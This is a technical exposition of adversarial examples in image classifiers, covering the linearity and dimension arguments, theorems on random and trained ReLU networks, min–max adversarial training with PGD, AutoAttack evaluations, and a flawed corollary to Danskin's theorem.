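Boundary tilting and the dot-product argument depend on the same quantity. Take a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin. The shortest change that brings an image x to the boundary has ℓ2 length |w·x|/‖w‖. Relative to the length of the image, this is

|w·x| / (‖w‖ ‖x‖) = |cos α|,

where α is the angle between the weight vector and the image. A relatively small change can therefore alter the label only if the weights are nearly perpendicular to the image. Tilting the boundary is one way to get there. High dimension is another, because two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of only about 1/√d.

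The table compares weights whose signs are unrelated to the image with weights whose signs all match those of the pixel values. Every weight has size 1/√d, every pixel value is 0.5 or −0.5 (as if mid-grey had been subtracted), and ε is 0.007.

| Signs of the weights | d | Typical score | Attacker's shift | Shift ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 784 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Random | 150,528 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
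| Matching the image | 784 | 14 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Matching the image | 150,528 | 194 | 2.7 | 0.014 |

With random signs, the score stays of order one while the shift grows as ε√d, so an ε that fails on an MNIST-sized image easily succeeds on an ImageNet-sized one. With matching signs, the score and shift grow at the same rate, so the dimension makes no difference. The ratio of shift to score doesn't depend on the size of the weights. If the weights had fixed size, as Goodfellow and colleagues assumed, random signs would make the score grow as √d and the shift as d, so the ratio would still grow as √d.

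Tanay and Griffin's first objection is therefore correct for classifiers whose weights stay aligned with the images as d grows, as in their SVM, whose weights looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. The objection fails when the weights are nearly unrelated to the image, so linearity in high dimensions suffices only with that extra premise. Whether the premise holds for deep networks is an empirical question. Any useful classifier must be somewhat aligned with its images to label them correctly, so real networks should fall between the two cases.

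### What happens as images get larger

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) make the same correction to the original argument in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They point out that designers set a network's initial weights at random, with variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, to keep the signal from growing or fading from layer to layer. Individual weights are then of order 1/√d, so the attacker's shift grows as √d instead of d.

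The proof covers a wide class of feedforward ReLU networks, including convolutional ones. It assumes that the weights average zero, have the variance just described and are uncorrelated, and that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. The sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries, which determines how much a small ℓ∞ attack can raise the loss, then grows as √d whatever the network's layout. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, because their shortcut connections break the assumption about variance. Its assumptions also don't hold after training, when the weights depend on the data and on one another.

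Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After standard training, the gradient sum still grew in proportion to √d. The networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable, but just as accurate on unaltered images.

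Copying pixels adds no information and need not make a network more vulnerable. A network could average each block of copies and process the result as it would the small image. Changing every copy by at most ε changes the average by at most ε, so an attacker would gain nothing from the extra pixels. The added vulnerability must therefore come from the networks that standard training produces, not from the data. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on PGD examples, the vulnerability depended less on image size as they strengthened the training attack, and eventually the dependence disappeared.

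One of their measurements may explain why a theorem about untrained networks predicts the behaviour of trained ones so well. During training, input gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap increased with √d. They suggest that away from its training images, a network tends to return to its initial gradients.

Enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures lack the fine detail of natural high-resolution images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* instead started from large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the subject matter stayed the same while d grew by a factor of 39. Its three datasets contain pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures (ResynthDB), for which the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one. The study trained 192 networks, using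 four designs and either standard training or one of three defences, and estimated the smallest change that fools each network with a many-step attack.

Robustness here is the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest images to the largest, the robustness of the best network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on the food pictures and more than 20 on the generated ones. Fooling an undefended ResNet-50 on the food pictures took a typical change of about one 8-bit step per pixel value at 64 pixels, and about a third of a step at 400.

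With random weights, the squared change should fall by a factor of 39, the same factor by which d grows, while with aligned weights it shouldn't fall at all. For comparison, the table gives the factors for individual designs, calculated from the study's results.

| Design | Food-30, standard training | Food-30, adversarial training | ResynthDB, standard training | ResynthDB, adversarial training |
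|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28 | 14 | 92 | 342 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 6 | 132 | 235 |
| EfficientNet | 14 | 13 | 8 | 23 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 7 | 5 | 26 | 26 |

On the food pictures, every factor is between 1 and 39, as expected for networks partly aligned with their images. Several ResynthDB factors are far above 39, so dimension alone cannot explain them. Shrinking a picture probably removes much of the fine texture that distinguishes one generator from another, so the networks at 64 and 400 pixels would learn from different features.

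In the 2026 study, adversarial training reduced the dependence on size much less than in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, and for three of the four designs on ResynthDB the dependence became stronger. The two training methods aren't equivalent, though, because the 2026 study's training attack stopped as soon as the label changed. Its networks therefore trained on images they only just misclassified, not on the worst ones within a fixed ε.

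The same study weakens a rival explanation based on geometry alone. If the images of each class spread smoothly over the whole space of pixel values, concentration-of-measure theorems imply that almost every image in high dimensions has a close adversarial example, whatever the classifier. The study estimated how much of the space each class fills by enclosing its images in a box with volume e^(−λd) in d dimensions. For the seed pictures, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96. Classes this concentrated violate the theorems' assumption that images spread smoothly over the space. The estimates relied on heavy data augmentation because each seed class had only 300 original images, but the trend was the same in all three datasets. The study concludes that the role of dimension is well established but still unexplained.

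### Networks with random weights

An untrained network has weights unrelated to any image, so it should behave like the random rows of the first table. A proof of this for a nonlinear function f must show that ‖∇f(x)‖·‖x‖ is much larger than |f(x)|, and that the gradient remains useful until the output changes sign. Bartlett and colleagues note that a random linear function in high dimensions satisfies the first condition with high probability. This first condition is equivalent to cos α being small, with the gradient in place of the weights.

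The first general proof didn't need near-linearity. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, consider random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They show that the gradient stays above a fixed size throughout a ball around a typical input. Following the gradient must therefore lead across the decision boundary after a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, even if the gradient changes direction along the way. The proof holds for any input distribution, but the path takes many small steps, so it explains why adversarial examples are close but not why FGSM finds them in one step. In a small experiment, they also trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd from even MNIST digits. With each image scaled to a Euclidean norm of 28, most images had an adversarial example within a few units.

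Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, show that random networks with one hidden layer are locally close to linear. For a d-dimensional input of length √d, the output and gradient are of order one, while the curvature of a smooth network is of order 1/√d. The gradient therefore hardly changes over any distance much shorter than √d, and a single gradient step of constant length is enough to flip the output's sign. The researchers describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. The proof for ReLU networks is different because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. It also requires the hidden layer to be somewhat wider than the input.

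Both of their theorems limit the width of the hidden layer to less than exponential in d, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be safe. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit, allows almost any activation function, and shows that these networks are vulnerable too. The proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input. This premise is weaker than the one Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, but it is enough for a one-step attack to work.

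Bartlett and colleagues had already extended the one-step result to networks with any fixed number of layers, but the constant multiplying 1/√d in their bound grows exponentially with depth. For a network with dozens of layers, the bound may therefore be too loose to guarantee anything at realistic image sizes.

For random networks, these theorems prove the premise that Tanay and Griffin found missing, namely that the score stays small while the shift grows. They assume that the weights are independent of the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, object that trained networks are not random, and that what holds at the start of training may not hold at the end.

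### Networks after training

Vardi and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained to separate two classes. The training method is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Many different networks can fit the same training data, and gradient flow's tendency to favour some of them is called implicit bias. Earlier theorems show that once such a network fits all its training examples, its weights approach a solution, not necessarily the best one, to the problem of keeping the weights as small as possible while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

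The theorem assumes that the m training images all have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, which limits m to roughly d at most. Under these assumptions, there is a robust network with one hidden unit per training image. Each unit responds only near its own image, so flipping a label requires changing the image by a fixed fraction of its length. Gradient flow converges to a different network, in which a change of order 1/√m relative to the image's length flips the label of every training image.

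The reason resembles the dot-product argument, with training images in place of pixels. In the network that gradient flow favours, each hidden unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images. Because the images are nearly perpendicular, an image's score depends mainly on its own term in each sum. An attacker can move along the sum of all the training images, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1. This direction is slightly aligned with every term, and the m small effects add up. High dimension matters because it allows many nearly perpendicular images. With m close to d, the relative change shrinks to about 1/√d, the same as for a random network.

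The direction depends only on the training data, so the same change works, up to its sign, on every image and on every network that gradient flow could reach. This offers an explanation of transfer that doesn't start from linearity. In experiments by Vardi and colleagues, the change also flipped almost all labels when there were many more training images than dimensions, a case the main theorem excludes.

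Their theorem covers only training images, and an attacker usually wants to alter new ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) covers new examples by assuming that the data form k clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. The training set can then be much larger than d. With enough training examples, gradient flow reaches a network that classifies new examples well, however many hidden units it has. Yet adding the same small change to every example flips the network's predictions, although a robust network exists for the same data. The network's accuracy on new examples rules out overfitting in the usual sense, which Tanay and Griffin had suspected as the cause in deep networks.

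The assumption about the clusters is hard to satisfy at realistic input sizes. The centres have length √d, so their coordinates are typically of size 1, and each example adds noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. For an ImageNet-sized input with σ = 0.1, the inequality can hold for at most eight clusters, even if their centres are exactly perpendicular. With σ = 1, it can't hold for any number of clusters. The constants in such a proof are rarely the best possible, but the theorem describes a mechanism in an idealised case and can't be applied to ImageNet as it stands.

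Both results count against the claim that high dimension makes fragility unavoidable, since a robust network exists in the same number of dimensions. They also show that training needn't remove the fragility that random networks start with. Neither result covers networks with more than one hidden layer.

Boundary tilting also has a counterpart in networks. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers training data that lie in a lower-dimensional linear subspace of the input space, with random initial weights and only the first layer trained. Each gradient update to a hidden unit's weights is a linear combination of training images, so it lies in the same subspace. The components of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keep their random initial values, and an attacker can exploit them even though they have no effect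 on the network's output for any real image.

In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, the SVM never tilted along directions in which the data had no variance, because doing so didn't help on the training data. A network's boundary, however, is tilted along such directions from the start by its random initial weights, and training doesn't remove the tilt. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' enlarged pictures have many of these directions. At 256 pixels per side, each picture has 196,608 values, but the pictures vary in at most 3,072 dimensions because the added pixels are copies. The argument doesn't carry over exactly to their convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in the image, but it suggests how extra pixels that add no information could make a network easier to fool.

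## Robustness as a min–max problem

Mądry and colleagues asked what quantity training would have to minimise to produce a robust network, and whether training could minimise it in practice. They largely set aside the question of what causes adversarial examples.

### The formula

Mądry and colleagues propose that training should solve

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

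In the formula, L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on an image x after an attacker has added the change δ. The attacker knows the weights θ and chooses δ after they are set, separately for each image. The maximum over S, or inner maximisation, is the highest loss the attacker can cause on an image with an allowed change. E averages this worst loss over the images and labels the network will be given. The outer minimisation is the search for weights that make this average as small as possible.

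Suppose one network has an average loss of 0.05 on unaltered images and 4 under the worst allowed changes, while another has 0.2 and 0.6. The second network is better under the min–max objective, although it is worse under the standard training objective.

Optimising for the worst case is much older than deep learning. Mądry and colleagues trace min–max formulations to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1939 and 1945 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. They also cite a 2009 book by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski on the later field of robust optimisation, which looks for the solution with the best worst case when some of the data are uncertain.

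In 2015, *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang and colleagues) and *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban) applied versions of the min–max formula to adversarial examples. Both groups considered the inner maximisation hard to solve, so they replaced the loss with its linear approximation and trained against one-step attacks. Shaham and colleagues tested their networks only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. At that ε, a perfect attacker could have turned every image grey and reduced accuracy to chance. Because versions of the formula were already in use, the main contribution of Mądry and colleagues was the claim that a many-step attack can solve the inner problem well enough.

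### What a small value would guarantee

If the cross-entropy loss on an image is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the network gives the correct label a probability above 50% and so classifies the image correctly. If the worst-case loss on the image is below 0.69, no allowed change can cause a misclassification, whatever method the attacker uses. The average worst-case loss over a set of images gives a weaker guarantee. Since the loss is never negative, an average of 0.069 would mean that at most a tenth of the images could be attacked successfully.

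This is a stronger claim than those made for earlier defences, because it covers all attacks within S, not just known ones. But it depends on the true maximum loss over S, and the loss that an actual attack reaches is only a lower bound on that maximum. The guarantee also does not cover changes outside S. For example, the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 lost accuracy sharply against attacks with ε slightly above 0.3.

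### Why the solution need not be a saddle point

Mądry and colleagues call their formula a saddle-point problem, but its solution need not be a saddle point in the strict sense, where neither side can gain by moving alone. Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* gives the usual local version, in which neither side can gain by making a small move alone.

In a simple example, the loss is (θ − δ)², where the defender chooses a single weight θ and the attacker chooses any δ between −1 and 1. The attacker picks whichever end of the range is farther from θ, so the worst-case loss is (1 + |θ|)². This is smallest at θ = 0, where it equals 1. But if δ is fixed at 1, the defender can reduce the loss to zero by moving θ to 1. The attacker would then prefer δ = −1, which raises the loss to 4. This problem has no saddle point, so the two could keep changing their choices in response to each other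 forever.

The example also shows why a fixed set of adversarial examples is poor training data. Weights that do well against the old attacks can be worse against new ones, so the attack has to be recomputed as the weights change. There is also no known efficient method that always finds strict saddle points. Cevher quotes a theorem that just deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even for smooth functions. Adversarial training needs only weights with a low worst-case loss, but there is no proof that it will find those in a deep network either.

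### Projected gradient descent and the training loop

To approximate the inner maximisation, Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attack climbs the loss, so it is really ascent. The name comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss.) Under an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
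3. Raise each pixel value by a small step α where the gradient is positive, and lower it by α where the gradient is negative.
4. Return any pixel value that is now more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for values outside the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

With Π for the projection, each round computes

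xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

On CIFAR-10, ε is 8 and α is 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value that was originally 100 can therefore move between 92 and 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient is positive twice, it goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient is negative in the next step, the value drops to 106. FGSM would move the same pixel straight to 92 or 108, depending on the sign of the gradient at the original image.

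FGSM is thus PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image. Both rely on the linear approximation that Goodfellow and colleagues used, but PGD computes a new gradient after each step of size α, so it relies on the approximation only over that distance and can follow a loss that curves within the perturbation set.

Training alternates between the two halves of the min–max problem. For each batch of training images, the program holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on every image. It then holds the attacked images fixed, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and takes an ordinary training step. It attacks the next batch using the updated weights. This method trains only on attacked images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues counted the losses on unaltered and attacked images equally.

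Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Each step requires its own gradient calculation, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training. They ran the attack from one random start per batch because an image gets a new start every time it reappears.

Adversarial training with PGD can fail in two ways. PGD may miss the allowed input change that raises the loss most, or a training step may lower the loss at the change PGD found without lowering the worst-case loss.

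### Many maxima of similar height

A deep network's loss is far from concave as a function of the pixel values, so an attack that only increases the loss can get stuck at a low local maximum. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD repeatedly from random starting points around the same image. In sets of 20 runs, the loss rose in much the same way each time and soon levelled off. They also ran the attack from 100,000 starting points for a handful of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers, for both standard and PGD-trained networks, but were much lower for the PGD-trained ones.

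The runs reached different maxima. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The perturbation set therefore seems to contain many separate maxima with similar loss, so it matters little which one the attack reaches.

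Some of the successful changes had a negative dot product with the loss gradient at the original image. If the loss were linear across the whole perturbation set, these changes would have lowered it. The changes also became less aligned with that gradient as ε grew. The linear explanation concerns small changes, so it is compatible with these results at the large ε used on MNIST, but a linear model does not describe everything an attacker can find there.

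From these experiments, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, will find much better maxima than PGD does. If the conjecture is right, a network trained to resist PGD should resist all first-order attacks. They compare this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it. Here the attacker is instead limited to using gradients, the basis of almost all optimisation in deep learning.

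Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated peaks of much higher loss could exist, and 100,000 random starts are very few in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions. The levelling-off of the loss is also weaker evidence than it looks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on networks that included those of Mądry and colleagues. They tried seven fixed step sizes, and with each one the loss tended to level off below the value that a better-tuned attack reached.

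The shape of the loss curves also does not reveal how robust a network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the MNIST format. Two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves but substantially different robust accuracy. The number of attack steps before the predicted label changed distinguished them better.

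### The headline results

The MNIST network trained with PGD classified 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. At ε = 0.3, it got 89.3% right under the strongest attack in the paper, 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 random starts. The CIFAR-10 network got 87.3% of unaltered images right and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. With standard training, the same design scored 95.2% and 3.5%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 8 points and raised accuracy under attack by about 42 points. Networks trained on FGSM examples at this ε had no resistance to PGD.

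Mądry and colleagues also tried an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which replaces cross-entropy with the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit. If PGD had missed many adversarial examples because of its loss function, this attack should have found some of them. It was slightly weaker than PGD on both datasets, leaving 94.0% accuracy on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST results show that the maxima are similar only up to a point. A single 40-step run of the attack reduced accuracy to 93.2%, and 20 random starts reduced it to 90.4%, so on nearly 3% of the digits the first start failed to change the label but another succeeded. This can happen even when the losses are tightly concentrated, because they can still lie on both sides of the value at which the label changes.

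### Testing the conjecture with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because many published defences had looked strong only against badly tuned attacks. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

The first two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size (Auto-PGD). They begin with steps of 2ε to explore the perturbation set. At set checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then continue from the best point found. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form this is

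−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit),

where z_y is the correct label's logit. It becomes positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. The version in AutoAttack is adapted to aim at particular wrong labels, and tries nine of them in turn.

The denominator keeps DLR unchanged when the logits are rescaled, which avoids a weakness of cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but pushes the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, although the adversarial examples still exist. This is a simple case of gradient masking. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence on which PGD failed for nearly this reason, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better.

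The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, using a linear approximation of the boundary at each step. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help, without using gradients. It stops after 5,000 queries.

The table gives the accuracy of the networks that Mądry and colleagues released. These may not be exactly the networks in the 2017 paper, because their accuracy on unaltered images differs slightly from the paper's figures.

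| Test | Uses gradients | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | – | 87.14% | 98.53% |
| Robust accuracy reported earlier | – | 47.04% | 89.62% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | yes | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | yes | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| FAB | yes | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | no | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| All four together | – | 44.04% | 88.50% |

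The CIFAR-10 results support the conjecture. Three years of work on better attacks lowered the network's robust accuracy by only 3 points, and the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other.

On MNIST, the strongest attack was Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Strictly, this doesn't contradict a conjecture about first-order attacks, but it undermines the idea that PGD can represent attackers in general. Mądry and colleagues had expected the guarantee to be stronger against attackers without gradient access. The difference is small, though. Auto-PGD ran here with few restarts, and Square Attack's 88.56% is only about a point below the accuracy reported earlier.

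The conjecture fails for some other networks. Croce and Hein tested 49 models from recent papers on defences, and AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one of them. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. In the most extreme case, a CIFAR-10 network from a 2020 paper by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under Auto-PGD with DLR, although both attacks are first-order. PGD on cross-entropy therefore estimates robustness well for networks trained against it, which is the case Mądry and colleagues needed, but not for every defence.

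Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the best possible attack. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two of AutoAttack's attacks past the default stopping time on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a subset of ImageNet. The attacks often found their best point only in the extra time.

### Danskin's theorem and a faulty corollary

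Even with a perfect attack, we would still need to know how to change the weights θ. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one image. To reduce it, we need to know how it varies with θ, but the change δ that maximises the loss also depends on θ. Accounting for this by differentiating through a 40-step attack would be awkward and take a lot of computation.

Danskin's theorem, published in the 1960s, avoids this. It requires the perturbation set to be compact (closed and bounded, as it is here) and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to be continuous. If only one change δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of φ is the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed. The worst change may shift as the weights move, but the shift has no first-order effect on φ, so the training loop uses the correct gradient in this case.

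If several changes tie for the maximum, φ can have a kink. The slope of φ in a direction h is then the largest value of h·∇_θL among the tied changes. A training step therefore lowers the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss for all of them.

In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues ignored this condition and stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of the worst changes lowers φ, as long as that gradient isn't zero. They set h to the gradient itself, correctly showed that φ rises in that direction, and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference holds for a smooth function, but at a kink a function can rise in both directions. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) pointed out the error and gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

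Cevher, a co-author, also gives a simpler counterexample. The largest value of θδ for δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains it, including δ = 1, for which the gradient with respect to θ is 1. The corollary implies that a step in the direction −1 reduces |θ|, but the step increases it. Because θ = 0 is already the minimum, this example leaves open whether the error matters away from a minimum.

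A case with two weights rules this out. Suppose the attacker has only two options, which give the losses θ·a and θ·b, with a = (1, 0) and b = (−2, 1). The worst-case loss is the larger of the two. These losses can be negative, but only the comparison matters. At θ = 0, both losses are equal to zero, and their gradients are a and b. The table shows the effect of a step of any length t > 0.

| Direction of the step | New θ | θ·a | θ·b | Worst-case loss |
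|---|---|---|---|---|
| −a | (−t, 0) | −t | 2t | 2t |
| −b | (2t, −t) | 2t | −5t | 2t |
| (−1, −3) | (−t, −3t) | −t | −t | −t |

Training against either option alone raises the worst-case loss, however small the step, because it raises the loss under the attacker's other option. Combining the gradients gives a direction that lowers both losses. The weighted average 0.7a + 0.3b is (0.1, 0.3), so the step is along (−1, −3). When the loss is convex in the weights, as it is here, every weighted average of the tied gradients is a generalised gradient of φ, according to the version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). The direction of steepest descent is opposite to the shortest such average, which here is (0.1, 0.3).

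Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), that generalises this calculation. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi takes a finite set of adversarial examples for the same images and searches for the best weighted combination of their gradients.

### How much the error matters

The landscape study makes the error harder to dismiss. PGD finds many different changes with nearly the same loss, which is reassuring for someone who wants a strong attack. But it also means that the worst change may not be unique, and the corollary requires it to be. Exact ties may be rare in a trained network, but near-ties can cause the same problem when training steps have a realistic length, because a step can lower the loss for one change while the loss for another rises above it.

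Training can still succeed after a step that raises the worst-case loss. In the two-weight example, suppose we repeatedly step by −a or −b, always against the option with the higher current loss, and against a when they tie. The worst-case loss rises from 0 to 2 on the first step, stays between 0 and 1 for the next eight, and falls to −1 on the tenth. The weights are then (−1, −3), exactly in the direction that the combined gradient would have given on the first step. Recomputing the attack at each step has averaged the two gradients over time. A deep network's loss isn't convex in the weights, so the same outcome isn't guaranteed there, but the example is consistent with the steady fall in loss on attacked training images that Mądry and colleagues observed.

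The experiments with DDi are mixed. Latorre and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD early in training and made training more stable. The theory covers the networks in this test, which had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network. For networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still performed better, and they write that current theory can't explain why. The corollary was wrong as a justification for adversarial training, but the method doesn't seem to depend on it.

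Mądry and colleagues had discussed two other gaps. First, ReLU networks aren't differentiable everywhere, which they considered harmless because training almost never lands exactly on the exceptional points. Second, PGD finds local maxima, not global ones. They replied that a local maximum is the global one within some smaller set of changes around it, so the theorem applies to that set. This is correct, again assuming no ties, but it guarantees progress only against changes in that set. Liang and colleagues warn that if the attack stops far below the true maximum, the gradient there can mislead the training step.

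### Maximising the loss is not maximising error

An attacker wants the network to be wrong. Researchers use cross-entropy in place of the error because the error is either 0 or 1 for each image, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the attack or the training. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker.

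Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so a defender who minimises it also limits the error. But an attacker who raises it may still leave the error at zero.

Cevher illustrates this with a picture of a dog and four labels. One change to the picture gives the dog label a probability of 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51, so the network is wrong. Another gives the dog label 0.26 and the three other labels 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the network is still right. The cross-entropy is 0.71 in the first case and 1.35 in the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the second change and misses the adversarial example.

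With only two classes this can't happen, because the network is wrong exactly when the correct class's probability falls below one half. With K classes, a correctly classified image can have a loss of almost ln K, which is 2.3 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.9 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. A misclassified image can have a loss as low as 0.69. The range in which the two goals can conflict grows with the number of classes.

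Robey and colleagues propose giving the attacker and defender different objectives. For each wrong label, the attacker finds the allowed change that maximises that label's logit minus the correct label's logit, then keeps the change with the largest difference. That change is an adversarial example if the difference is positive; otherwise, no allowed change is one. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting images. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker no longer maximises the same loss that the defender minimises.

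On CIFAR-10, their attack matched AutoAttack's estimates for leading robust models. Training with it gave robustness comparable to standard adversarial training algorithms and avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines late in training. The attack has to be run separately for every wrong label, which means nine times per image on CIFAR-10. Since the final robustness was only comparable, the choice of loss can't be the main limit on adversarial training.

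Their further claim that the substitution "voids all guarantees" on robustness is too strong. The upper bound holds for every change in S, so if the true worst-case cross-entropy is small, the worst-case error must be small too. The inference from loss to error fails when the worst-case loss is large, as it is on CIFAR-10, where more than half of the test images can be attacked successfully. There, further changes in the loss may have little to do with the number of errors.

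How much this mismatch matters depends on the network. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to the targeted DLR loss lowered the measured accuracy by only half a percentage point. For a 2019 defence by Zhang and Wang, the same switch lowered it from 64.42% to 37.29%. Such gaps can also come from vanishing gradients, so they don't measure the effect of the mismatch alone.

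### What the min–max view explains

Standard training is the special case of the min–max formula in which S contains only the zero change. This explains why standard training can produce fragile networks, and why more of it may not fix them.

The min–max formula doesn't explain why training produces models that have adversarial examples. Vardi and colleagues' explanation for two-layer networks depends on the behaviour of gradient flow, which plays no part in the formula. The formula is the same for a linear classifier, an RBF network or a deep convolutional network, and for inputs of 784 or 150,528 pixel values, so we can't use it to predict which of them will be easier to fool.

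The generality of the min–max formulation is also its main strength as a guide to training. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack finds the worst change only if the network is close enough to linear across the perturbation set. The min–max objective is the same either way, so when the one-step attack fails, the problem is that the inner maximisation needs a better solution. The linear explanation offers a reason why the inner maximum is so large.

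## Linear classifiers, where the two views give the same equation

For a linear classifier, the change from the dot-product argument is an exact solution to the inner maximisation. We can therefore compare the two views without the approximations that deep networks require.

### The worst-case margin

Suppose the labels y are 1 and −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b. The margin of an image is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. A change δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the most damaging choice is δ = −εy·sign(w), which lowers the margin to

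y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

FGSM finds this change in one step. The usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the input gradient is −yw times a positive number. That number doesn't affect the signs, so every step of PGD would go in the same direction as the FGSM step. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that the stronger attacks developed for deep learning therefore offer no improvement over FGSM on linear models.

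If ℓ is the loss as a function of the margin, the min–max problem becomes

min over w and b of E [ ℓ( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁ ) ].

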